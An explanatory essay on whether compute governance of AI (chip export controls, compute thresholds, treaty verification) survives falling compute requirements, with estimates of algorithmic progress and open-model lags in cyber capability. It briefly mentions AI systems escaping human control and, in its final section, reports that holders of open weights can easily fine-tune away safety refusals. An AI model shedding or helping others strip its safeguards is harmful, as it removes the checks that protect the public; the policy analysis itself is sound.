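# AI risk strategy when dangerous capabilities no longer need much computing power

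## Why computing power became the lever for controlling AI, and what decoupling means

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to control artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that practise it count, monitor or withhold the specialised chips on which developers build their most capable models. They reason that a developer without the chips cannot build the model. Since 2022 the idea has moved from academic papers into export law and regulation.

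Its weak point is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of fewer calculations. If they go far enough, a dangerous model will no longer need an amount of hardware that anyone would notice. Decoupling means the weakening of this link between what a model can do and the compute its developer needs. (Trade specialists use the same word for the separation of American and Chinese supply chains, which is a different matter.)

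### Training, inference and effective compute

During training, chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust an AI model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers call using the trained model inference, as when someone types a question and the model computes an answer.

Training an AI model and running it both consist of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total used to make a model, and inference compute is the amount used to run it. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular service gives so many answers that together they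 can use far more than training did.

Training with more computing power has reliably produced better models. When developers increase computing power, data and parameters together, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Performance on real tasks improves less smoothly and sometimes jumps. Companies have responded to the steady decline in error by spending more on each generation of models.

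*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how investment becomes capability in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h is the price-performance of hardware. That budget yields performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms, so *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, as chips deliver more computation per dollar and researchers find better architectures and training methods, so the same investment buys more performance.

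Algorithmic progress is improvement in f_a, which means reaching the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and hardware. A laboratory that repeats last year's run on the same chips, with methods three times as efficient, has tripled its effective compute without buying more chips.

At the end of training, the model is a file. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify without paying for the training.

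### Why chips, and not data, algorithms or people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for controlling AI through compute. Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government that wants to control the process has to control at least one of these. Algorithms and data are easy to copy once published. In the 1970s, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Civil liberties limit how far a government can control skilled people, and there is no good measure of talent.

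Chips are easier on four counts:

- **Detectable.** A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues describe data centres the size of several football fields, with the power draw of tens of thousands of households and cooling plant to match.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can shut others out, if need be by unplugging it. While one user occupies a chip, another cannot use the same computing power.
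- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, and from that estimate how large a model the owner could train.
- **Made by few suppliers.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. That makes chip production a chokepoint, a stage that most users must pass through and that few parties control.

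These properties have limits even if we set algorithms aside. An operator can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its machines are computing.

Three kinds of policy rely on the four properties. Compute thresholds depend on the fact that operations can be counted. A developer that exceeds a set amount of training compute has to report, test or otherwise answer for the model. President Biden introduced the first threshold by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked that order on taking office. The European Union wrote a threshold into its AI Act in 2024. Chip export controls rely on the small number of suppliers and the ease of withholding a physical good. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Treaty verification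 depends on being able to detect and count compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement under which states ban training runs above a certain size, gather large chip clusters into monitored data centres and let rivals check compliance.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. This limited use suits a measure that tracks danger only roughly. Barnett's treaty relies on the threshold much more heavily, using it to define what nobody may build.

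Sastry and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms they propose for governing compute. Each year, they wrote, a given level of performance takes less, cheaper and more scattered compute, which makes that compute "somewhat less governable". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to the approach. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), treaty inspectors therefore have to watch a growing amount of compute over time, or a large amount from the start. The same work warns that AI systems may take over much of the research behind better algorithms, which would speed up the erosion.

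### Cheap to train is not cheap to run

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for training, but may then run on a cluster of only a few.

This gap explains why so much policy concentrates on training. A regulator who waited for deployment would have to find every machine that hosts a copy, including stolen copies and copies the developer gave away. Although serving millions of customers takes data centres, an attacker needs only one copy. When a capability takes a lot of computing power to create but little to use, the right time to control it is before the weights leave the developer. Barnett argues that the right time may be even earlier, because no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a finished model.

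Conversely, a fairly small model may do little harm in ordinary use but considerably more when its operator uses a lot of computing power at run time. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the techniques: sampling many answers, having the model reason at length in writing, combining several models, or adding software that lets a model act step by step. With these techniques, a model can show frontier-level capability while staying below a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

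If dangerous results take a lot of inference compute, perhaps only large clusters can supply it, and Barnett's treaty would already monitor those. He finds this somewhat reassuring, but the reassurance seems temporary. *Beyond Training* argues that efficiency gains also shrink the compute signature of capable inference, so a detector tuned to today's signature will miss later, smaller ones.

A capability that takes little computing power both to train and to run is much the hardest to govern through hardware, because neither training the model nor using it stands out. Evidence that one requirement is low doesn't establish that the other is. A steep fall in the computing power needed for training reveals little about how much is needed to run the resulting model at a dangerous level, and a model that fits on a laptop may have taken an enormous amount of computing power to train.

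### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

According to Sastry and colleagues, whether efficiency gains defeat compute controls depends on which kind of capability matters, relative or absolute. Matching the best model of 2023 takes less compute every year, but the compute needed to build the current year's best model has been rising.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses this observation to distinguish two policy aims. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems of the day, whatever they can do. For example, a government may want to know how fast the leading laboratories are advancing, or want fewer countries to be able to join them. A fixed-capability target concerns a specific level of capability. Her examples are the skill to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Reaching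 such a level may be extremely expensive at first, but the cost later falls.

Toner explains the difficulty with a thought experiment. Suppose advances in physics kept reducing how much uranium a small nuclear weapon needs and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually, anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would grow more invasive each year and catch less. Toner thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not.

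Export controls can therefore succeed at one aim and fail at the other. They will not stop someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but they have a much better chance of limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of leading chips that a frontier cluster may contain. Toner was replying to a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep misusable AI away from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. She is open to all three measures for other purposes, but she objects to the goal of blocking access indefinitely. She would rather use the delay before a capability spreads (the adaptation buffer) to prepare defences.

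Some people respond that the frontier still matters most, because whoever has the best model can defend against weaker ones. Toner grants that this may work to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues had already named biotechnology as a likely exception, since the attacker's advantage there may be too large for even a superior model to overcome. For such dangers, the fixed level of capability matters however far ahead the leaders are.

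Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, and a policy against that danger may target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. Barnett's treaty has what Toner would call a fixed-capability target, although it restricts the largest training runs and so looks aimed at the frontier. Its purpose is to ensure that nobody ever builds a model above a certain level of danger, and that level stays the same as methods improve. The treaty therefore shares the weakness of other fixed-capability targets. Barnett accepts that its threshold for training runs would have to fall as algorithms advance, and that states would probably need to restrict some AI research as well.

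### Three degrees of decoupling

People who disagree about whether compute still matters are often talking about different degrees of decoupling.

**Weak decoupling** means that a given capability soon takes little computing power to reach, while the frontier still takes a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It scores 126 on Epoch's general capability index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, scores 146 and took roughly a fifth as much training compute, by Epoch's estimates. Part of that gain requires more compute at run time, because the version that scored 146 reasons at length before it answers. Even so, it is hard to dispute that the training compute needed for a given capability is falling.

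Pilz and colleagues explain how capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. Better efficiency has an access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because developers at every budget, including the largest, can get more performance for the same money. Economic incentives may push in the same direction. When DeepSeek's efficient models led many commentators to predict lower demand for chips, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* made the opposite forecast. As of late 2026, weak decoupling has been observed. It undermines fixed-capability targets more each year but leaves frontier targets largely intact.

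**Intermediate decoupling** would mean that large spending also stops buying a meaningful lead. Reading handwritten digits is a narrow example. Programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company that spent a billion dollars on the task today would gain almost nothing over a student with a laptop. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that general models are headed the same way, because returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies that scale far faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage.

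All three later co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which qualifies the claim. Rich and poor developers converge on measures with a ceiling, such as the share of short coding tasks a model gets right, but the rich developers' lead can last on measures without one, such as the length of the task a model can complete. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends on which measure matches the harm or benefit in question, and no theorem settles which one does.

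*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the break has already happened. It points to GPT-5, which outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI used less compute for pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. But the paper also attributes GPT-5's advantage to scaled-up work in the later stages, which uses compute too. The example shows a very rich developer moving its effort from one stage to another, but it doesn't show that a poor one can keep up. Intermediate decoupling remains in dispute. If it happened, monitoring the developers that use the most compute would no longer cover all of the most capable models, and frontier targets would fail as fixed ones do.

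**Strong decoupling** would mean that a new method lets someone reach a dangerous capability with little computing power the first time anyone achieves it. For example, a handful of researchers with a few gaming graphics cards might discover a way of training models that needs a small fraction of today's data and computation. Their first working model could break into a power grid's control systems, even though no large laboratory had built anything like it before.

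Barnett discusses such dramatically more efficient paradigms but calls them more speculative than the rest of his analysis. He also considers a world in which ordinary algorithmic progress makes a single consumer GPU enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That route would leave time to see the danger coming, because large laboratories would probably have built equally capable models earlier and at great expense. Strong decoupling removes both the high cost and the early warning.

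The nearest precedent is AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sastry and colleagues point out that it reached superhuman performance with about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. However, it does only one thing, and it came from Google DeepMind, not a small team with gaming cards. No general-purpose model has arrived that way, and in late 2026 strong decoupling is still a hypothesis.

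## How fast the training cost of a fixed capability falls

A fixed-capability target can hold for longer if the compute needed to train that capability falls slowly. If the compute falls by a factor of three each year, a small group could train the same capability on eight chips about nine years after an enormous first training run. If it falls by a factor of sixty each year, the group could do so in less than two and a half years. Published estimates span this range, largely because researchers have counted different things.

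### What the estimates count

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If the old method took 10^24 FLOP to reach a test score and the new one takes 5 × 10^23, the gain is 2. To estimate an annual rate, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long because models soon reach the maximum score.

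The familiar figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. The figure covers only pre-training, not the later training that teaches a model to reason at length.

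In 2025, Anson Ho and other researchers used Epoch's general capability index to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Their main method gave a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families, and two alternative methods gave about 10 and 20. They tried to exclude distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs. Ho later reviewed the evidence in an Epoch AI newsletter, where his best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That guess covers all stages of training and counts better data as progress. He added that it could easily change.

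*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figure. Scher separates two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how soon developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best models for a given growth in compute. Someone who wants to keep a known capability out of reach needs to know the catch-up rate. Scher sees no reason to exclude distillation from that rate, since developers who are catching up can learn from a stronger model or train on its outputs.

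He took models from 2023 to 2025 and grouped them by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least training compute. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose himself, gave a 57-fold fall, which he rounded to 60. His overall expectation was a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

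The individual trend lines range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. Scher acknowledges that the method is sensitive to outliers, since any model whose compute is badly underestimated will set the record for least compute. A critic in the comments argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, inflated the estimate because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded the point but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Scher's central guess was that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release would take 20 times less compute, and the critic's was about 13 times less. Both thought 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catch-up.

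The high estimates include gains from models that cost more to run, as one of Scher's checks shows. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs more to run because it reasons at length and uses many more words per answer. Scher considers this unimportant for catastrophic risk, because even the higher cost is small compared with what many malicious groups could spend.

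The lower estimates have problems too. Ho's 2024 model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this error, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the model's estimate. A simpler comparison gives some support for a severalfold gain each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, from which Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

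### Gains that grow with scale

If methods improved 22,000-fold in eleven years, researchers should be able to identify the improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system at a time and measure how much worse the system performs. They started from a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

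Most of the changes reduced the computing power needed for training by less than a factor of 2. Together, including the switch from the LSTM to the newer Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for three changes the team did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that activate only some of their parts for each word) raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

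Much of the missing factor seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues write the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where a developer who needed compute C with the old method needs C/f(C) with the new one. Earlier work had mostly treated f as a constant. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a higher prediction error to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

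In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Like the first change, this correction hardly mattered for small training runs but became valuable as runs grew.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as the 2023 level for notable models, the switch to Transformers improves training efficiency 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction improves it 3.7-fold. The improvements that work equally well at every scale add a factor of only 2.6. Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms, and on that measure the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed total. The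 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain is still 6.5 times that total.

For small developers, this implies much slower progress than the usual figures suggest. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP gained only about 20-fold from all the algorithmic progress of the period, less than the 32-fold gain expected from a decade of Moore's law. The usual figures describe developers who were also increasing their training compute, and part of the apparent improvement in methods came from training Transformers at ever larger scales.

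However, 10^16 FLOP is a tiny amount, and what counts as small keeps changing. Eight H100s, the Nvidia chips common in AI data centres, can perform more operations in three months than the 2023 level at which Gundlach and colleagues find a 3,360-fold gain. A developer with modest resources today therefore already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. Scale dependence will hold such a developer back only if future innovations also work best on much larger training runs.

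Past rates are also a poor guide to future ones, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. If developers kept one current design and only increased its training compute each year, their algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would show no improvement after the first model when measured against ordinary Transformers. The cost of matching today's capabilities depends on improvements over today's methods, and a long trend measured from an obsolete baseline is weak evidence about those improvements.

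The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Ho points out in the Epoch AI newsletter that the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in a curve's slope produces a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They ran no experiments on data and did not cover the reasoning training that has driven much recent progress. Ho thinks scale dependence does not easily explain why models improved over the past year although training compute grew little, and he suspects the reason is better data.

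### How much of the progress is better data

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading because it covers all progress not explained by compute. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it now written by other models. In the best direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

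Changing both together improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, well below the usual figure of 3. Patel and Han give several reasons for the gap, including that some improvements help only at scales they could not afford to test. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have less capacity to spare for poor text. If so, better data partly offsets the disadvantage that Gundlach and colleagues found for small developers. Public text collections are also free for anyone to download.

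The cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, while his own replica, nanochat, costs $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and engineering tuned to the hardware 2.5. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. If he is right about the hardware, everything else reduced the cost 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, but far below the catch-up rates measured on recent models.

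### How much compute the discoveries took

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a government could in principle slow algorithmic progress by limiting the compute available for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on 36 past pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates from the original papers how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware they ran on.

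Many of the 36 algorithmic innovations took very little computing power to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all its models, on one machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, although testing some of them required a lot of hardware. Capping operations at the level of GPT-2's training run would have ruled out only about half of the 36, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

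His figures leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale, and everything that closed laboratories never published, all of which would raise the true amount of compute used. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, so the innovations may have needed less than the papers report. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the compute required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. That amount would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

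A study from the University of Chicago seems to point the other way. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate innovations that help at every scale from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scales. They combined three that help at every scale in a scaled-down GPT-2 and measured a 3.5-fold gain. For the Transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, they estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the original translation results. Their co-author Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch, guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He concludes that export controls will slow progress by making major breakthroughs harder to find and confirm, but won't stop it.

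The Transformer shows how both studies can be right. Its inventors needed only eight graphics processors to demonstrate it, so Barnett's caps would hardly have affected them. Its largest benefits appeared only when other developers trained it with far more compute, and a cap would have restricted that training. Sanderson and colleagues define compute dependence by the scale at which an innovation brings its benefits, and they note that researchers often first find compute-dependent innovations in small experiments.

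A compute cap might also have kept people from recognising the value of techniques they had already discovered. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, looked unremarkable in 2019 because researchers mostly tested it on small models that had memory to spare, and it became valuable only with later, larger models. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. That is a fair answer, but Barnett's record suggests that a cap strict enough to prevent most discoveries would have to cover ordinary university research. Restricting the research directly is a separate policy with its own difficulties.

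### From a frontier run to eight chips

Suppose that the first model with a dangerous capability takes C0 of training compute, and that the amount needed to match it falls by a factor of g every year. The requirement reaches a lower level, C1, after t years:

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

Let C0 be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Let C1 be the computation that eight H100s can complete in 90 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation C1 is about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The training requirement has to fall 20,000-fold to get from C0 to C1.

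| Fall in required compute per year (g) | Basis | Years until eight H100s suffice | Years on the same budget, with chips improving 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, 2012–2023 | 13.3 | 9.9 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 10 times | Ho's later guess, all training | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | Scher's median | 3.6 | 3.3 |
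| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The last column allows for cheaper hardware. Barnett cites compute per dollar improving about 1.3 times a year, so a group with a fixed budget can treat g as 1.3 times larger. This shortens the wait by almost two years at the 3-fold rate but hardly changes it at the 60-fold rate. A group that can afford 80 chips instead of eight also waits less, by about two years at the 3-fold rate and one year at the 10-fold rate.

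The formula assumes that the compute requirement falls at the same rate at every scale, so it underestimates the wait if innovations save proportionally less in smaller runs. An innovation that cuts a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run tenfold may cut a 10^23 FLOP run only twofold. In an invented example where the requirement falls tenfold a year until it reaches 10^25 FLOP and threefold a year after that, getting down to eight H100s takes about 7.2 years instead of 4.3.

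These rates are based on average scores on general benchmarks or on prediction error, so they don't measure danger directly. The cost of training a model to have a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, may fall faster or more slowly. A government would be unwise to plan on nine years, because the 3-fold rate excludes post-training and the cost of matching the models of 2023 to 2025 fell considerably faster than that. Four years seems a more reasonable basis for planning, and the evidence does not rule out two. These periods begin when someone first builds the model, which may be before the public hears of it.

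### The case for a cheap new paradigm

The formula applies only if somebody first uses the 5 × 10^26 FLOP for training. Under strong decoupling nobody does, so C0 is already low and there is no wait.

The human brain's low power consumption is weaker evidence about training compute than it seems. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 can draw 700, and people who think dangerous capabilities could be trained with little compute often begin with this comparison. Low power consumption shows that neurons are efficient hardware, but the brain may still perform many operations, and estimates of how many differ enormously.

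Byrnes relies more on how the brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out more or less random. The whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used this same design to learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which they evolved to do. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. He guesses that a system built on it could reach human level after training from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.

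If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligent system once the method is known. Knowing the location of every large data centre would then be only slightly useful. He expects the step from a first impressive result to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He thinks such systems are probably five to 25 years away, but admits that nobody really knows.

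An obvious objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found the method. Byrnes grants that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he points out that the Riemann hypothesis also remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and its eventual proof may still be elegant. Others expect language models to reach superintelligence first, or to discover the new method themselves. Byrnes mostly just says he disagrees and doesn't argue the point at length, though much of his case depends on it.

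This is consistent with Byrnes's view that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach allows, so very large algorithmic gains have to come from new approaches. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that one change of architecture, from the LSTM to the Transformer, accounted for most of the gains they could reconstruct. But the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, which favoured the developers who had the most. Byrnes's argument requires a new approach whose advantage is greater when compute is scarce.

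A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* post objected that even a simple core of intelligence could take a long time to turn into working algorithms. New technologies usually work badly before they work well, and a crude early version would give some warning. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, an essay against sudden leaps in AI capability, argues that brains are reasonably close to the limits of efficiency, so intelligence requires predictable amounts of compute. One reader responded that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the leap from chimpanzees to humans. That leap is the best evidence for Byrnes's view, though it took evolution millions of years and we have no instructions for repeating it. Neuroscientists still disagree about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, and he hopes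 they keep failing until someone knows how to make an AI that learns the same way safe.

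## How capability spreads without a large training run

The four-year planning figure applies to a group that trains a dangerous model from scratch on eight H100s. Most groups have no reason to do that. They can download a finished model and adjust it with a little extra training, copy skills from a stronger model, shrink a model until it fits on cheap hardware, or pay a company to run one for them. These methods take far less compute than a frontier training run because another developer has already done that run. A capability can therefore reach the public within months, long before a small group could train a model with that capability from scratch.

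### Downloading a finished model

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimates that training the model used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about 57 years at 40% utilisation.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023, so on this measure open models have not been catching up.

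Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public tests, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Still, tuning can't account for all of the recent progress. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that the newer Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

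A lag in months measures how long open models take to match a given closed model, so it doesn't show how far the frontier has moved in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on a widely used index. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag should worry a government that wants to keep a particular capability from spreading, though the nine-point gap is some comfort if its goal is to keep the best closed models ahead.

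Downloads spread new capabilities only as long as a few companies that can afford large training runs keep publishing the weights. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the leading open models of the previous year had all come from China, whereas earlier ones had almost always been Meta's. Companies also change their minds about publishing. Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping its models closed. A few decisions to stop publishing could lengthen the lag for future models, but nobody can recall weights that are already public.

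### The lag on cyberattacks

General indexes are weak evidence about specific dangers. For hacking, the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. Among the open models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

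AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. Together the two tests give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

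The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The lag in biology, for example, could be longer or shorter. AISI also declines to predict whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

Later tests suggest that the hardest skills spread more slowly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when asked to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

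In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so Epoch's higher figure doesn't prove that the lag has grown, but it does make it harder to argue that the lag is steadily shrinking. Either way, defenders who plan around the arrival of an open model have about half a year to prepare.

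### Fine-tuning and the loss of safeguards

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of data. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on text generated by R1, DeepSeek's own much stronger model. The fine-tuned model answered 62% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version.

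This kind of training takes little compute. Anson Ho estimates in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to transfer R1's skills. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in less than three days. Generating the training text takes additional compute, but the fine-tuner doesn't have to repeat Alibaba's pre-training.

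Users can also undo an open model's safety training. A closed developer can watch for misuse, filter requests and ban customers because it controls access to the model. After an open release, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says people with the weights can often reverse easily. Refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of the recent open models.

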